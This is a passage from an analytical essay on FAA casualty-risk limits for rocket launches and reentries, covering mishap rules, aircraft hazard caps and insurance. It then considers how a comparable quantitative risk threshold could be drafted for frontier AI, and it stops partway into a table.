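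The committee is right that when a whole class of vehicles fails a limit and the FAA then waives it, the limit produces more paperwork than safety. Its claim that ignoring reliability is a defect is less convincing, because the FAA designed the test that way. Even where an abort is impossible, the result can still lead a company to choose another landing site or a path over fewer people. The old rule for unproven vehicles was meant to have this effect.

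An "extremely remote" standard would also require an estimate of how likely a failure is, which the test was meant to avoid. The committee itself calls the flight record statistically insignificant. Even if all 54 reentries had been flawless and had used the same vehicle, they would show, at 50% confidence, only that the vehicle fails less than about 1.3% of the time. A claim that a disaster is extremely remote would therefore have to rest on engineering analysis, and Cross and Vesely found that such analyses had predicted too few failures for new rockets. A test that took reliability into account would also largely duplicate the collective limit, which reentry vehicles already have to meet.

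The FAA's case for the test is strongest for launches. Separating the consequences of a failure from its probability shows where better evidence would change a decision. If a launch would hurt almost nobody however the rocket failed, the company and the agency don't need to argue over how often it fails. This makes a conditional limit attractive wherever failure rates are unknown, including for frontier AI. The FAA also expected the test to add little work, because analysts already need the casualty areas and population densities to calculate Ec. In its latest proposals, the agency acknowledges that this was too optimistic for reentries.

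### The proposals of November 2026

The FAA's three proposed changes, which Jspace News describes, would deal with parts of these complaints but leave the limit of 1 × 10⁻³ in place. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on 24 November, still lists all three as proposed rules.

One FAA proposal would settle how to calculate harm when a rocket strays off course and an abort may follow. Section 450.108(c)(4) limits conditional expected casualties (CEc) in uncontrolled areas to 1 × 10⁻², or 0.01, in these cases. Some companies calculated one figure for flights that end in an abort and another for flights that stray outside the limits of a useful mission, while others counted only one of the two. The FAA wants a single average of both outcomes for each kind of failure in each significant period of flight. It calls this a clarification, but it could change which companies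 meet the limit. Suppose 90% of such failures end in an abort that causes 0.002 casualties on average, and the other 10% cause 0.05. If the two outcomes are calculated separately, the second is five times the limit. The average is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068, which is below the limit.

Another proposal would let companies switch off the abort system for one phase of flight and turn it back on later. Currently, they may stop relying on it only once an abort would not materially reduce the risk at any point in the rest of the flight. The change makes sense for rockets that cross land on their way to orbit. Launches from Florida to the space station typically pass over parts of Europe with the upper stage still firing, and Wilde notes that an abort there can't keep all the debris off populated areas and may increase the risk.

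The remaining proposal concerns random reentries, in which a vehicle's orbit decays naturally and nobody controls where it comes down. The operator could skip the CEc calculation by showing that the vehicle would break into pieces too small for any single event to be expected to hurt several people. The FAA reasons that the debris would spread over a very large area, most of it probably thinly populated, so separate pieces are unlikely to cause multiple casualties if the launch meets the collective limit. It expects each applicant to save about 60 hours of engineering work, worth $5,777.

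The Columbia study supports this reasoning. The chance of two or more casualties was about a tenth of the chance of at least one, even though the debris fell on land. Wilde also cites Aerospace Corporation research that found a reentry is very unlikely to hurt several people unless it produces pieces at least 25 feet (about 8 metres) long or drops debris on one of the most crowded places on Earth.

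But the exemption would not apply if the operator had any control over the vehicle's path, or if the vehicle had used its engines to lower the lowest point of its orbit below 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres). The committee was mainly concerned with capsules that fire their engines to return to a chosen landing site, and these would still have to meet the conditional limit or obtain a waiver.

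## Checking the limit against experience

A licence depends on predictions about how often a rocket fails, how it breaks up and where the pieces land. Flights test some of these predictions within a few years and others hardly at all.

### From the countdown to the mishap report

Before each flight the company checks a list of conditions, which eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* calls flight commit criteria. Staff watch the hazard areas for people, boats and aircraft. They check that the weather matches what the analysis assumed and that every safety-critical system is ready. The company must also choose a launch time that keeps the rocket away from objects in orbit. For an inhabited object such as a space station, the chance of a collision can't exceed one in a million, unless the rocket stays a set distance away, for example 200 kilometres.

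These checks keep the flight within the conditions that the analyst assumed, but they don't test the analysis.

When the company compares the flight data with its predictions, it may find an *anomaly*, meaning anything that departs from what is normal or expected, even if the flight was successful. If the anomaly is relevant to public safety, the company has to deal with it before the next flight.

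A more serious event is a *mishap*. The company must tell the FAA immediately if somebody has died or been seriously injured, and within 24 hours otherwise. It has five days to send a preliminary report, which includes where hazardous debris landed. It then investigates the root causes itself, gives the FAA the results, and takes steps to prevent a recurrence before it flies again, unless the FAA approves something else.

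### What should count as a mishap

eCFR's *Part 401—Organization and Definitions* lists nine results that make an event a mishap. Some concern the public, such as a serious injury or debris outside the hazard area. Others may concern only the company and its customer, such as the unplanned loss of a vehicle or a failure to complete the launch as planned. If a booster topples over on its landing barge with nobody for miles around, that can be a mishap too.

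A company that learns by flying has good reason to want a narrower definition of a mishap, since an investigation can delay its next launch. But most of what we know about how rockets fail comes from failures that hurt nobody. None of the 50 mishaps the GAO counted in 433 launches hurt a member of the public, so a definition limited to actual harm to the public would have left the FAA with nothing to investigate.

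Under the regulation, a company can tell the FAA before a test what it is testing and what damage might result. If the damage stays within that description, it does not count as a mishap, provided that nobody dies or is seriously injured, no outside property is damaged, and no hazardous debris leaves the hazard area. This seems reasonable, because the exception removes only the duty to investigate. A failed test still counts as a failure in estimates of failure probability, because the rule for those estimates has its own definition of failure, which makes no allowance for damage that the company expected.

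The exception does make much depend on what the company says beforehand. Astronomy's *FAA warns 'catastrophic' spaceflight mishaps pose threat to aircraft* (2026) reports that, according to an April 2025 environmental assessment, SpaceX expects its Starship rocket to break up during reentry and drop debris in the ocean up to 25 times a year for each stage. If a regulator routinely accepts such forecasts, it could record few mishaps even when a lot of debris falls.

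The FAA can also let a company fly again before the investigation ends if it decides that the mishap did not endanger public safety. It did this after Starship's seventh test flight exploded in January 2025. The eighth took a similar path and also exploded over the Caribbean. The FAA had judged the danger to the public, not the chance of success, so the second explosion doesn't prove the decision wrong. But airliners again had to avoid debris, while the first explosion was still under investigation.

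### What a record without casualties proves

The Air Force's 5,000 launches were too few to show which of two limits was better, and the 433 that the GAO counted are weaker evidence still. If p is the chance of a casualty on each launch, the chance of n launches in a row without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The table applies this to records of different lengths, assuming that an accident hurts one person.

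| True chance of a casualty per launch | 433 launches | 2,000 launches | 5,000 launches | 30,000 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ (the limit) | 96% | 82% | 61% | 5% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 88% | 55% | 22% | about 0.01% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 65% | 14% | 0.7% | practically 0 |

Even 2,000 launches at three times the limit would more likely than not hurt nobody. By the method that the FAA uses for demonstrated reliability, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than the limit would take this many launches without a casualty:

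n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

The United States made 217 commercial launches in 2025 (Novelly, 2026, *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*). At that rate, 30,000 launches would take 138 years, and rocket designs would change almost completely over that time.

The clean record still provides some evidence that launches meet the limit. If someone at first thinks it equally likely that the risk is at the limit and that it is ten times the limit, then after 433 launches without a casualty she should put about 60% on the first possibility. If any of those launches had caused a casualty, she should instead put about 89% on the second. One accident would therefore shift her estimate much more than 433 launches without one.

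Even a very long flight record would put a bound only on the chance of an accident, while Ec also depends on how many people an accident hurts. A rocket with a 1-in-100,000 chance per flight of an accident that causes 100 casualties has an Ec of 1 × 10⁻³, ten times the limit, yet it would have a 74% chance of flying 30,000 times without hurting anybody.

The record also comes from particular rockets on particular routes. Most licensed flights now use proven vehicles such as SpaceX's Falcon 9, and many of them may be far below the limit. Their success is weak evidence that a new rocket is safe when its calculated risk is just under the limit.

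It is more useful to test the parts of the calculation that concern events common enough to count. If analysts predict that 2% of flights will fail, they should see about nine failures in 433 flights, and 50 would show that the prediction was badly wrong. The GAO's count of mishaps doesn't settle whether such a prediction is right, because not every mishap is a failure in this sense. Each break-up also tests the predicted pattern of debris. The average harm from a failure is harder to test, because to confirm a conditional limit of 1 × 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, assuming one casualty per harmful failure, the FAA would need about 3,000 failures that hurt nobody.

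### The same limit at 200 launches and at 10,000

Collective risk has no yearly cap, so the permitted total grows with the number of launches. The chances in the last column are based on the assumption that each accident causes one casualty.

| Launches a year, all at the limit | Expected casualties a year | Chance of at least one casualty in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
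| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |

The first row is close to the number of launches in 2025, and the last is the government's goal for 2035. With 10,000 launches a year, a regulator could keep every launch within the limit and still expect a bystander to be hurt in most years.

The limit on individual risk, one in a million, also applies per launch. In Florida, Starship has environmental clearance for up to 44 launches a year from one pad, and the Air Force has approved two more pads that could together handle 76 a year. If one person were at the individual limit for all 120 launches, her chance of death or serious injury would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, close to Wilde's figure for an American's yearly chance of dying in a car. The true figure should be lower, because nobody is likely to be in the place with the highest risk at every launch, but the rule doesn't guarantee that.

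There is a case for leaving the limit as it is. Each launch brings its own benefits, and a company that flies safely shouldn't be refused a launch because others have flown a lot. Rockets also become more reliable with practice, as in Cross and Vesely's example, so ten times as many launches don't necessarily mean ten times the risk. But a company can use that improvement to fly over more people and still keep its calculated Ec within the limit. Only a yearly cap, such as the shared risk budget that the FAA suggested to its rulemaking committee, would prevent this.

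### Starship 7 and the cap on aircraft

The FAA did have a yearly cap on risk to people in aircraft until June 2026. To protect them, it closes an *aircraft hazard area* before a launch. This is the airspace where a given aircraft would have more than a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris able to cause a casualty. The FAA may also plan a *debris response area* under the rest of the flight path, which stays open unless the rocket breaks up. Controllers then have to clear it while the debris is falling.

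On 16 January 2025, Starship's seventh test flight broke up over the Caribbean. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026), in *We're Too Close to the Debris*, used flight data and recordings to trace what happened next. At 5:49 pm Eastern time, controllers told pilots that a rocket had exploded and ordered them to avoid the debris zone. A Delta airliner flying from San Juan to Atlanta turned sharply south. Another 20 planes appeared to make sudden turns to leave or avoid the area, and dozens more probably had to change course during the 86 minutes it was closed. Debris damaged none of them. One airliner with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel, and its pilot declared an emergency and flew through the closed zone to land in Puerto Rico.

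SpaceX took 15 minutes to report the explosion, and some controllers first heard about it from pilots who had seen it, according to Wall Street Journal findings recounted in Astronomy. Steve Jangelis of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wrote that four Starship flights had needed debris response areas and that the FAA had activated only one within the required six and a half minutes. The Air Current, citing the Journal, reports that FAA documents described a "potential extreme safety risk" to aircraft.

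SpaceX replied that "no aircraft have been put at risk" and that the debris had stayed within areas agreed beforehand. The FAA says that debris from past mishaps fell within or "near" the response areas. SpaceX gave the government its estimates of where the debris fell, but neither has published them, so outsiders can't check either statement. SpaceX's claim that no aircraft were put at risk is too strong in any case, because a plane that crosses a debris zone because it is short of fuel is at some risk even if nothing hits it.

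After the eighth flight exploded in March, the FAA diverted 18 aircraft, put 40 into holding patterns and delayed 171 departures by an average of 28 minutes. For the ninth flight, it extended the hazard area from about 885 to 1,600 nautical miles and required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours. Closing more airspace beforehand is safer than clearing it in a hurry, but it delays more flights. The FAA does not provide the second stage of protection, debris response areas, over oceans or where it has no radar, according to its safety alert to pilots, *SAFO 26001 Airspace Management Considerations Space Launch Activities* (2026).

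The yearly cap dealt with a different problem, how many flights could pass near a launch that was going to plan. Air traffic controllers normally work to a limit of one in a billion for a fatal accident from any one hazard. Holding every flight to that standard would have required closing very large areas. The FAA's *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk to Space Missions* (2024) therefore allowed a flight near a launch up to a hundred times that risk, a 1-in-10-million chance of a death on board, but capped such flights at 6,412 in any 12 months. The hazard area itself stayed closed, and flights through a wide belt around it counted toward the cap.

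The odd number comes from a simple calculation. The FAA wanted 95% confidence that no fatal accident would occur in 80 years, which it took as an average lifetime. If accidents happen at a rate of r a year, then

e^(−80r) = 0.95

r = −ln(0.95) / 80 = 0.000641

which is one accident in 1,560 years. Dividing this rate by the risk per flight gives the cap:

0.000641 / 0.0000001 ≈ 6,412 flights

The 95% is the chance of 80 years without an accident if the calculated risk per flight is right. It isn't based on a record of flights, so "confidence" is too strong a word. If the true risk were ten times higher, the chance would fall to 60%. But the FAA assumed that every counted flight carried the maximum risk, and most would have carried much less. The cap therefore had a fair margin for error, though nobody could say exactly how much.

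The FAA's Executive Safety Council removed the cap by memo on 8 June 2026, according to Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*. SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market four days later. The most dangerous airspace stays closed. Head describes the cap as applying to the outer portions of the hazard areas, while the 2024 order applies it to the belt outside them. Under either description, the number of flights that may bear the extra risk no longer has a fixed limit.

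Keeping the cap would have meant closing much more airspace or launching less often. At 200 launches a year, it allowed about 32 exposed flights per launch, and at 10,000 it would have allowed fewer than one. Jangelis estimated that one proposed hazard area over Florida could affect up to 200 commercial aircraft an hour.

But the 2024 order justified a risk per flight above the normal standard by capping the number of flights exposed to it, and it told staff that its conditions "cannot be applied piecemeal". Doubling that number would lower the chance of 80 years without a fatal accident from 95% to 90%. If 10,000 launches a year each exposed 100 flights to the maximum risk, the FAA should expect a fatal accident about once a decade. The actual risk would probably be well below that, but a regulator that drops a cap should state what rate of accidents it now accepts.

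### Who and what the limit leaves out

The cap mattered more because the collective limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ excludes people in aircraft. They are covered only by a one-in-a-million limit on the probability of an impact, which is the same for a two-seater as for an airliner. A one-in-a-million chance of debris bringing down an airliner with 283 people aboard would amount to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, nearly three times what the FAA allows for everyone on the ground. This is an upper figure because many impacts wouldn't bring an aircraft down, but it is for one aircraft, and the launch rule doesn't add up the risk to all of them. Ec also excludes indirect dangers, such as an aircraft running out of fuel while waiting for airspace to reopen.

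For a launch to orbit, the limits on collective and individual risk stop applying when the rocket reaches orbit. The regulations define *reentry* as a deliberate return, so neither the launch limits nor the reentry limits cover a spent upper stage that stays in orbit and falls back uncontrolled months later. A company that takes the more careful course and brings the stage down under control must meet the reentry limits or aim for open ocean.

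The FAA's *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2023) proposed requiring companies to remove discarded stages from orbit within 25 years. Launch companies questioned the agency's authority to require this, and SpaceX said the proposal "grossly underestimates the costs", as ProPublica reported. The FAA has since withdrawn the proposal, according to SatNews' *FAA Rescinds Proposed Orbital Debris Rule Amid Industry Pressure and Regulatory Reassessment* (2026).

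Falling satellites may be a bigger risk than launches. An FAA report to Congress estimated that by 2035 they could kill someone every two years, according to Behind the Black's *SpaceX blasts FAA for claiming falling satellites could by 2035 kill someone*. That is as much harm as 5,000 launches a year at the limit would cause. SpaceX rejected the estimate, objecting that the study behind it relied on a 23-year-old analysis of Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up completely, according to Niles's *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*. This objection is serious because the estimate depends on how many fragments survive reentry. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the remaining risk is more than double the combined risk of all 217 launches in 2025, assuming each was at the limit.

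The FAA may soon count fewer people near the launch pad as well. On 7 December 2026 the Transportation Department announced a proposal to exclude launch-company personnel from the assessment of harm from debris, so that it "covers only the general public", Novelly reports. A second proposal would excuse companies from the FAA's ground safety rules at commercial sites on government land if they use federal safety services the agency has already approved. The public has 30 days to comment. The two proposals bring the number of pending changes to the launch rules to 11, according to *FAA Examining 11 Rules to Streamline Commercial Space Activity* (Daleo, 2026).

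The effect of the first proposal depends on whose personnel it covers. The limits already exclude the launching company's own staff, so dropping them from the analysis would save work without changing any limit. But the staff of rival companies at the site now count as members of the public. If the FAA excluded them too, a launch could pass with a lower Ec even though the same people were standing in the same places.

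### Insurance against the rarest accidents

A company must also be able to pay for the harm it does. Under Part 440 of the regulations, it has to buy insurance, or show that it has equivalent funds, up to the *maximum probable loss*, which is the largest loss the FAA thinks a launch could reasonably cause. For third parties, the FAA counts any loss with at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. For government property, and for government staff involved in the launch, the cutoff is 1 in 100,000.

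Suppose that a launch has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing at least one casualty, a 1-in-a-million chance of causing at least three, and a 1-in-10-million chance of causing at least ten. The company then needs enough cover for ten casualties. At $3 million per casualty, that is $30 million, plus any property damage. This calculation separates small accidents from rare large ones, which Ec averages together. It also covers more kinds of harm than Ec does, because bodily injury under eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions* includes sickness, shock and mental anguish.

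No flight record can confirm a probability of 1 in 10 million, since that would take about 30 million launches. The FAA has to rely on the same models of failure and debris that it uses for Ec, but for the rarest outcomes, where the models are least certain. If the models are wrong about those outcomes, victims' claims can exceed the insurance.

The statute provides for this by dividing the cost into layers. The company's insurance pays first, and the law never requires more than $500 million of cover for third parties or $100 million for government property. The government may then pay third-party claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress has to appropriate the money, and this part of the scheme has an expiry date, which Congress has extended several times. The company is liable again for claims above that layer.

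The arrangement spares a launch company from insuring against a disaster that could bankrupt it, and it gives victims a better chance of compensation. It also means the company doesn't pay the full price of its largest risks. A premium may rise if a flight path crosses a town, but once the required cover reaches $500 million, the company doesn't have to buy more insurance if the worst possible accident becomes more severe.

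## Writing a comparable limit for AI

The launch limit fits on one line of a table because other rules already define a launch, a casualty and the public. A similar limit for frontier AI would need equivalent definitions first. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made an early and detailed case for trying to set one. They noted that companies were releasing models without stating what likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. A company that writes down a limit in advance can less easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It can also compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and put its effort where the risk is greater.

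Their example limit, which leaves the numbers blank, is that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. They did not want such a limit to decide releases by itself, the way the launch limit decides launches, until risk estimates become more reliable. For now they would use it mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger required safeguards.

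### Per release, per year or per company

The closest equivalent of the launch rule would limit the risk of each release. This suits a regulator because somebody can stop a release before it happens. But a launch is over within hours, while a release may last for years. A company can withdraw a hosted model after a month, whereas people may keep using published weights for a decade. Two releases with the same risk per month could differ more than a hundredfold in total risk.

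A limit per release also gives companies a reason to split their releases, since a company that sells one model as five specialised versions gets five allowances. A limit per model would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, as the FAA already does for rockets. Neither limit caps the total risk. If ten companies each released 20 models a year at 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per model, the total would be 0.02 expected casualties a year, the same as 200 launches at the limit.

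The alternative is to limit the risk per year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business cycle, but note that a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, and a one-year window would miss that harm. A drafter could deal with this by counting all the harm a release is likely to cause later toward the limit for the year of release. This matters most for published weights, which the company can't recall.

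A yearly limit on each company would also cover stolen weights and models that the company uses only internally, neither of which involves a release. Its weaknesses are that a start-up with a thousand customers gets the same allowance as a company with a hundred million, and that the total allowance grows with the number of companies. Still, it looks like the best of these options, because a regulator can inspect and fine a company. The regulator would have to revisit the limit if many more companies entered the market.

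### Which harms, and to whom

Casualties are the easiest harm to count, and Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easy to measure, without neglecting the others. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also covers human rights and economic stability, which have no obvious unit. A limit on casualties alone would miss most cyberattacks, since these usually cause financial losses rather than deaths.

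Including property damage in the limit requires a dollar value per casualty. New York's new AI law treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries the same as more than $1 billion of property damage, or about $20 million per casualty. The launch insurance example used $3 million. A drafter can avoid choosing a value by setting separate limits for casualties and damage, though a company could then reach both.

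The same choice arises for different hazards, which could each have their own limit or share a combined one. Koessler and colleagues point to the FAA's switch from separate limits to a combined one. That switch helped rockets whose risk came entirely from debris, and a combined limit for AI would likewise favour a developer whose risk came almost entirely from biological misuse. But bystanders have no reason to care which hazard hurts them, so a combined limit is still the better measure for them.

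Debris from a rocket plainly comes from that rocket, but the cause of an AI-related harm can be harder to establish. One possible test is whether the harm would have happened without the model. Koessler and colleagues think this includes too much, and suggest counting only direct effects. Harm from a criminal's use of the model would then count against the developer, but the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI would not. That still leaves the question of how to count harm when an attacker uses one company's model to find a software flaw and another's to exploit it. Counting all of the harm against each company is cautious and simple, while dividing it between them would need a formula that nobody has yet agreed on.

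Third parties are harder to identify for AI than for rockets, because AI users are also bystanders. A nurse who writes emails with a chatbot has not agreed to the risk that a stranger will use the same chatbot to attack her hospital. Companies also adapt each other's models for their own products, which makes it harder to tell users from producers, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

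Leaving out users, as the launch limits leave out passengers, would exclude a large part of the population from protection. It makes more sense to ask whether the harm came from the victim's own use. If it did, and the user knew about the risk, a separate and looser limit might be fair, like the one for neighbouring operations personnel at a launch site. Everyone should count as a third party when the harm comes from somebody else's use.

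### Total risk or added risk

For harms that predate frontier AI, such as criminal attacks on hospitals' computers, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what would exist without it. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

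The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. Developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models, according to Ziosi and colleagues, who warn of a "boiling frog" effect in which the total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline rises with it. Suppose the chance of a successful biological attack without AI is 1% a year, and each new model is allowed to add up to 0.1 percentage points. If companies compare each model with the one before, ten models can pass while the yearly chance doubles to 2%.

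Comparing a model with its competitors has some merit, because blocking a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally dangerous one for free. In the 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards in roughly this situation. But every company can make the same argument, and Koessler and colleagues fear that each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

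If the baseline were fixed, companies couldn't raise it by releasing more models. The drafter could define it as the risk that would exist if nobody had released a frontier model after a stated date. That risk would get harder to estimate every year, as the world without those models became more hypothetical.

### Whether benefits count

The launch limit is the same whether a rocket carries a cancer experiment or an advertisement. A limit for AI could instead allow more risk where the benefits are greater. Maritime regulators did something similar when they worked out how much benefit should accompany each expected death, taking the ratio from aviation and using company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

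Subtracting lives saved from lives lost would be riskier still. If a medical model saved 1,000 lives a year, its developer could offset these against a 1% yearly chance of killing 100,000 people, and the expected net deaths would be zero. Most of the people killed would not be the patients who had benefited. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and safety is at stake.

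It is better to consider benefits when setting the limit than when checking a particular model against it. Otherwise a company whose model exceeds the limit can justify the excess by claiming a larger benefit. Benefits that reduce the same harm should be an exception. If a model helps hospitals repair their software, fewer attacks will succeed, and the risk estimate should include that reduction.

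A limit for AI could take costs into account as many industries do. They combine a ceiling on risk, which companies must meet whatever the cost, with a duty to reduce risks further until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In Britain, a company may stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. For AI, this duty would require developers to keep working on safety even when their risk estimates are well below the ceiling.

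### What a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ would allow

Suppose that a government gives each AI company the number from the launch rule, but per year: at most 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties. If only one kind of accident is possible and it causes N casualties, its yearly probability p must satisfy

p × N ≤ 0.0001

p ≤ 0.0001 / N

| Casualties in the accident | Highest permitted probability per year | Average time between accidents at that rate |
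|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion years |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 80 trillion years |

Each row uses the whole allowance, so a company facing several kinds of accident would have to make each one rarer still.

These figures are far stricter than the limits people in the field have suggested, even as illustrations. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want developers to state their limit as probability times severity per unit of time, or, where severity is hard to quantify, as a described scenario with a probability attached. One example they give is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. If such damage hurt 1,000 people on average, this limit would allow 100 expected casualties a year,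 a million times the figure above. They meant to illustrate the form of a limit, not to recommend that level, but the example shows how much limits that look reasonable in writing can differ.

A "comparable" limit could also be much looser than 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties a year. If a government allowed the whole AI industry the same yearly risk as 200 launches, the total would be 0.02 expected casualties. An accident with 1,000 casualties could then have a probability of up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and one with a million casualties up to 2 × 10⁻⁸. The drafter therefore has to say whether the AI limit should be comparable to the limit for one launch or to the total for the launch industry.

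### Stricter limits for larger accidents

Under a single limit on expected casualties, the result can depend almost entirely on the probability assigned to the most extreme scenario, which is the hardest number to estimate. If an analyst puts the chance of human extinction from a model at one in a million a year, the expected casualties come to 8,000, which is 80 million times the limit. The model then fails no matter what the developer does about ordinary accidents. If another analyst puts the chance at zero, the same model may pass.

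Regulators of dams, chemicals and floods often use a curve instead, known as an F–N curve. F is the yearly frequency of accidents with at least N casualties, and the curve sets a ceiling on it for each value of N. A simple version is

F(N) ≤ 0.0001 / Nᵃ

where a larger value of a makes the rule stricter on big accidents. If both axes use logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with a slope of −a.

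| Accidents with at least | Permitted yearly frequency, a = 1 | Permitted yearly frequency, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 casualty | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 casualties | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 casualties | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000,000 casualties | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

When a = 1, an accident ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. If only one size of accident is possible, this is the same as a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ on expected casualties. With many possible sizes it is looser, because the expected number of casualties is

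Ec = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

An accident with three casualties adds to each of the first three terms, so the sum counts it three times, once for each casualty. A company that reached the line at every accident size up to a million casualties would have an Ec of about 1.4 × 10⁻³, or 14 times the limit. A drafter who wants to control both the total and the large accidents therefore needs both rules.

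When a = 2, an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare. The argument is that harm can grow faster than the number of casualties. A country can treat and compensate the victims of many small accidents and learn from what went wrong. One very large accident may overwhelm the hospitals and government that would do this. If an accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, and a low average over billions of years would not make up for the loss.

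The argument against it is that each casualty matters equally, however many other people are hurt at the same time. With a = 2, the permitted frequency of an accident with one casualty is a million times that of an accident with 1,000. Under this rule, one accident with 1,000 casualties counts as much as a million accidents with one casualty each, which would hurt a thousand times as many people. A regulator who took this literally could spend heavily on preventing rare disasters while more people died in ordinary accidents.

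I find it hard to see why 1,000 casualties in one place should count for so much more than 1,000 in different places. The case for extra strictness is convincing only for accidents large enough to stop a society from functioning.

A drafter could keep a = 1 for most of the range and add a separate ceiling on the probability of any accident from which a society could not recover. Arguments about extinction would then affect only that ceiling.

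### Borrowing from nuclear power and aviation

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators choose their limits by looking at other industries or countries. In *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, Zamalloa-Chion (2025) collected such limits with AI in mind, including the F–N curves that American dam engineers and Dutch flood planners use. The table shows a few figures from both works.

| Field | Limit | What it applies to |
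|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour | Failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| UK nuclear power | 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year (unacceptable above), 1 × 10⁻⁶ (broadly acceptable below) | Death of a member of the public |
| Nuclear power, several countries | 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁷ a year | Large release of radioactivity |
| US hospitals | 1 × 10⁻⁷ a year | Sudden, widespread structural failure |
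| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year (unacceptable), 1 × 10⁻⁶ (acceptable) | Accident with 1,000 deaths |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 × 10⁻⁹ a year (unacceptable), 1 × 10⁻¹¹ (acceptable) | Accident with 1,000 deaths |

Britain and Switzerland differ by a factor of 100,000 on what is acceptable for an accident of the same size, so people can cite the Swiss figure to support a strict limit for AI or the British figure to support a loose one.

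The aviation figure is the most quoted and perhaps the easiest to misuse. Campos and colleagues convert it to one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years of continuous flight. With 10,000 planes in the air at all times, that would mean one event every 11 years. Real airliners have fatal accidents more often, because the limit concerns failures of the aircraft, while crashes also result from bad weather and human error. Most serious AI risks involve human misuse, which a standard for equipment is not meant to cover.

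AI also has no natural equivalent of a flight-hour. If a company counted each chatbot request as a flight-hour, and the chatbot answered a billion requests a day, a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁹ per request would allow an average of one catastrophe a day.

The British nuclear limit causes a different problem, because it caps the risk to each individual. Few people live close enough to a reactor to bear the highest risk, but a frontier model could endanger almost anyone. If each of the world's eight billion people faced a risk of death of 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, the "broadly acceptable" level, 8,000 would die each year on average. An individual limit that works well for a power station would be far too loose for AI without a collective limit as well.

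Regulators can also justify a nuclear limit by comparing nuclear power with something that does the same job. The US nuclear regulator compared reactors with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. Regulators can't make that kind of comparison for AI, because people use it for many different jobs, from homework to drug design.

The borrowed figures do support a rough upper bound. If engineers must keep the yearly chance of a hospital's sudden collapse to 1 in 10 million, an AI company needs a very good reason to accept a higher chance of an accident that would hurt a million people. Zamalloa-Chion similarly argues that tolerance for AI risk should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper. But he doesn't want regulators to demand "fake low probabilities" from companies, and he thinks caution matters more than perfectly calibrated estimates.

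### What companies have written down

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published. They rated each one from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria taken from the proposals by Campos and colleagues. Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others reviewed it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

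Meta scored 22% for defining how much risk it would accept, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. Almost all the other companies scored below 10%. No company combined a probability with a severity, but xAI, OpenAI and Magic put at least rough numbers on severity. The table shows what the hypothetical limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties a year would require of xAI and OpenAI.

| Company | Harm it describes | Probability it accepts | Probability per year under the hypothetical limit |
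|---|---|---|---|
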